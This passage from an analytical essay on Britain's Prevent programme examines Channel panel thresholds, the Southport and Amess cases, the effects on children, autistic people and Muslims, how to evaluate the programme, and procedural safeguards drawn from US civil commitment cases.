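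Those extra cases might include a future killer. But the legal test still mentions only terrorism, which British law defines as violence for a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Officials can argue that a boy who admires mass killers meets that test because a fascination with violence may come before an ideology. The thresholds review makes this argument, which is plausible for some boys. For others, the panel would be predicting that they will acquire a belief and then act on it, which is less likely than either step alone.

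It is also uncertain whether adoption would have saved the girls. If a panel had taken Rudakubana on in spring 2021, his parents had agreed, and he had seen a mentor for a year, the last routine review would have been in spring 2023, more than a year before the attack. Adoption might still have changed him, or led someone to discover what he was planning. But the failure is better evidence that he needed continuing contact with some service than that he needed this particular one.

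### Ali Harbi Ali and the wrong moment to stop

Prevent adopted Ali Harbi Ali's case after staff at his school in Croydon referred him in 2014. A panel offered him a mentor to discuss his beliefs. According to *Lessons for Prevent*, the system had worked well up to that point. The mentor met him once, and Ali hid his real views. He later said he had nodded along so that people would leave him alone. The police had commissioned more meetings, but none took place, and the panel discharged him in 2015. In October 2021, he stabbed the MP Sir David Amess to death at a meeting with constituents.

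Anderson found many failings after that first meeting, mostly due to poor judgement, poor communication and a lack of follow-through. He also wrote that there could be "no assurance" that Prevent would have discovered how far Ali had gone, even without the errors. A person can still deceive a mentor over five meetings. William Shawcross's 2023 *Independent Review of Prevent* has a section on deceptive compliance among ideologically driven offenders.

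This case gives panels a reason to raise the closing threshold. If people can pretend to have changed, a cautious panel will keep them in the programme longer and ask for more proof. The thresholds review found that some panels already kept cases open after the risk of radicalisation had fallen, because they worried about other dangers and didn't trust other services to deal with them.

No practical rule for closing cases would have covered the whole period before Amess's murder, because Ali killed him more than six years after leaving Channel. If panels kept every case open for seven years and kept adopting 1,810 a year, they would eventually have about 12,700 open cases, or 80 per panel. If support lasted one year, each panel would have about 11. Nearly all of the extra people would be harmless, and they would spend their late teens and early twenties being monitored by a counter-terrorism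 programme. It would make more sense to make sure the mentor's meetings take place.

### Who pays for a lower threshold

Officials have a strong reason to lower the threshold after each attack and little reason to raise it again, because a killing leads to an inquiry and a pointless referral seldom becomes public. The thresholds review found that frontline staff had become less willing to take risks since Southport. Some local staff had begun screening out referrals, against the rules, to protect police colleagues from the workload.

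Much of the burden falls on children. The Children's Commissioner for England's *Violence-fixated children referred to Prevent, and then sent back again* (2026) reports that at least 65% of the children's referrals from schools and colleges were sent back to education. Some of those children may have been dangerous and others harmless, but the schools and colleges that had asked for help were left to deal with all of them. FE Week's *Statutory Prevent duty led to over-reporting of referrals in colleges* reports that an independent commission on counter-terrorism law found a similar gap, with staff using Prevent because there was "no other system in place" for young people with complex needs.

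Autistic people are also heavily overrepresented in the figures. STV News reports that 1,833 of the people in the latest release, or 18%, had a record of autism, and 36% had at least one mental health or neurodevelopmental condition. Teachers may be mistaking intense interests for dangerous ones, and some autistic teenagers may in fact be easier for extremists to recruit. The thresholds review suggests that part of the figure comes from practitioners who refer people to Prevent to get them a diagnosis or treatment sooner.

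The new principles instruct staff never to dismiss a Prevent concern because of someone's mental health or neurodivergence. This responds to real mistakes, such as officials attributing too much of Khairi Saadallah's behaviour to mental illness before he murdered three men in a Reading park in 2020. But Rights & Security International's *New Prevent guidance overrules doctors about neurodivergence, mental illness* objects that the guidance could undermine clinicians' judgement. That worry is justified if psychiatrists feel obliged to report remarks they have good reason to think are symptoms. The Home Office could let clinicians treat such remarks as symptoms as long as they record their reasons.

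Evidence on how Prevent affects Muslims is harder to interpret. According to Prevent Watch, a group that campaigns against the programme, the UN Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination recommended in 2024 that Britain suspend the Prevent duty and adopt safeguards against profiling. In 2026 the committee regretted the lack of detail about what the government had done to remove any discriminatory effect. The thresholds review, by contrast, found that staff might be slower to refer Islamist cases. Both problems could exist, since a teacher who can't tell strict religious practice from extremism may report a devout pupil and miss a violent one. Rights & Security International's *RSI reveals that Prevent guidance on ‘ideology’ is missing* reports that the Home Office has given referrers specific guidance on only two categories of concern, incels and fascination with mass violence.

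The official figures record ethnicity more often than religion. Where officials knew a person's ethnicity, Asian people made up 18% of referrals but 14% of adopted cases, while white people made up 68% of referrals and 76% of adopted cases. Police and panels were therefore less likely to adopt the cases of Asian people than those of white people. This is consistent with over-referral of Asian people, but a different mix of concerns could also explain it, and officials knew the ethnicity in only about half of referrals.

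People can also have a record without knowing it, even if no panel adopts their case. The Channel guidance advises councils that a privacy notice on the Home Office website may be enough to notify these people without contacting them directly. A boy could therefore go through police databases and a panel discussion without ever hearing about either, so he couldn't correct mistakes in his file. In 2020, the High Court in London ruled that the Metropolitan Police had unlawfully kept a boy's data long after officers had closed his case. He had been referred to Prevent when he was 11.

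### What evaluations of Channel can show

The National Audit Office found evidence that Channel helps the people it supports. It also found that it is hard to prove that Prevent reduces terrorism, so it could not reach its usual verdict on value for money. These findings are compatible because the support can help people who would never have attacked anyone.

The Home Office says that Prevent has supported more than 6,000 people since 2015. That figure does not measure how many attacks were prevented, and the group is too small to show whether the programme prevents them. Even if one in 100 of those people would otherwise have attacked, and Channel halved the risk, a trial would need about 9,400 people, half in the programme and half outside it, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

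Researchers can measure whether people's scores on the assessment framework fall while they are in Channel, but those scores have three weaknesses. Panels use them to decide when to close a case, so they are partly judging their own work. People tend to enter Channel when they are doing badly and might have improved anyway. Someone like Ali can also give the answers a mentor wants. The Week's *Vast majority of deradicalisation programmes ‘ineffective’* reported in 2018 that many British programmes had claimed success rates above 90% in self-evaluations, before an outside study found most of them ineffective.

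A better method would use the inconsistency between panels. If one council takes on a kind of borderline case that its neighbour turns away, researchers could follow similar people in both areas for a few years and compare arrests for violence, new referrals and whether they stay in school. Councils differ in other ways, so this would be weaker than a randomised trial, but it would include people who never received support.

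### What civil commitment requires

American courts have thought harder about safeguards for people the state wants to confine in psychiatric hospitals because they may be dangerous. *Addington v. Texas* (1979) began when a mother asked a court to commit her son, Frank Addington, indefinitely. The Texas Supreme Court held that the state need only show that its case was more likely true than not. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and required at least "clear and convincing" evidence.

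Chief Justice Warren Burger reasoned that a standard of proof divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides, and that a person who could lose his liberty should not bear as much of that risk as the state. But Burger refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial. He thought psychiatry too uncertain to provide it, and pointed out that a sick person also suffers if a court wrongly denies him treatment.

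*Addington* sets how sure a court must be but, like Prevent, does not set how dangerous the person must be. The judges in Monahan and Silver's survey could therefore accept a 26% likelihood of violence without breaking the rule.

A year later, in *Vitek v. Jones*, the Court considered what a state must do before moving prisoners to a mental hospital for compulsory treatment. It required written notice, a hearing at which the prisoner can see the evidence and answer it, an independent decision-maker and written reasons. The case closely parallels compulsory influence, because the Court relied partly on the fact that the hospital would subject the prisoner to mandatory behaviour modification. He was already in prison, so he had little physical freedom left to lose.

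Channel has far weaker safeguards than either case requires. The police need only reasonable grounds for belief, and the person can't attend the meeting. The lower standard is right for an offer of mentoring, because the person can decline the offer.

But consent comes late. By the time the boy's parents hear about Channel, officials have already searched databases, asked other services about him and discussed him in his absence. Consent doesn't cover any of those steps, and it protects him less when refusing Channel may lead to the police managing his case. Prevent most needs safeguards at these stages, and the safeguards should get stronger with each step that he cannot refuse.

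### What a fair procedure needs

A fair procedure starts with a written test that names the harm, the evidence and a time period. A comparison would be easier to apply consistently than a percentage, given what Slovic and Monahan found. The panel could ask whether something the boy has done makes him much more likely to injure someone in the next two years than other pupils who say similar things. If not, he may still need help, but there is no good reason for a counter-terrorism programme to provide it.

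Officials should record reasons for closing a case as well as for opening one. The thresholds review found that panels sometimes rejected cases without telling the police officers who had sent them why, so the officers couldn't learn from the decision. Recorded reasons also help the next person who reads the file. The government's first inquiry into Southport found that officers had not considered carefully enough what three referrals meant together.

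The boy should have a chance to answer before a panel adopts his case. He might explain that he was quoting a film, or that someone else had used his account. Ali's example shows that a calm denial proves little, so the panel should give most weight to answers it can check. If telling someone about a referral would warn a real plotter or endanger a witness, a senior official outside the case could approve a delay, for a fixed time and with written reasons.

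Somebody independent also has to review decisions. Britain has a complaints unit and an Independent Prevent Commissioner, Tim Jacques. The Home Office revised his terms of reference in October 2026, and Prevent Watch's *The Home Office marks its own homework* (2026) argues that the new terms fail the test of independence. The group opposes Prevent altogether, but a department still shouldn't be able to define the job of the person who checks it. A reviewer should be able to order a council or police force to correct a record. The reviewer should also examine a random sample of cases, including closed ones, because reviewing only the cases that end in murder will repeatedly suggest that the threshold was too high.

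Support should have an end date, which the panel can extend only by giving fresh reasons. English mental health law similarly allows detention for assessment for up to 28 days, during which the patient can ask a tribunal to release him. Channel should set a minimum as well as a maximum for support, so that a panel can't discharge someone like Ali because nobody arranged the other meetings.

Deleting records is the hardest safeguard to design, because it can destroy the pattern that would reveal a danger. Rudakubana's first referral might have meant little alone, but he was referred three times within 16 months. A rule that deleted a closed referral after two years without a new concern would have kept the first two on file when the third arrived. The same rule would also have deleted the counter-terrorism file of a boy referred at 13 for one stupid remark before he reached 16.
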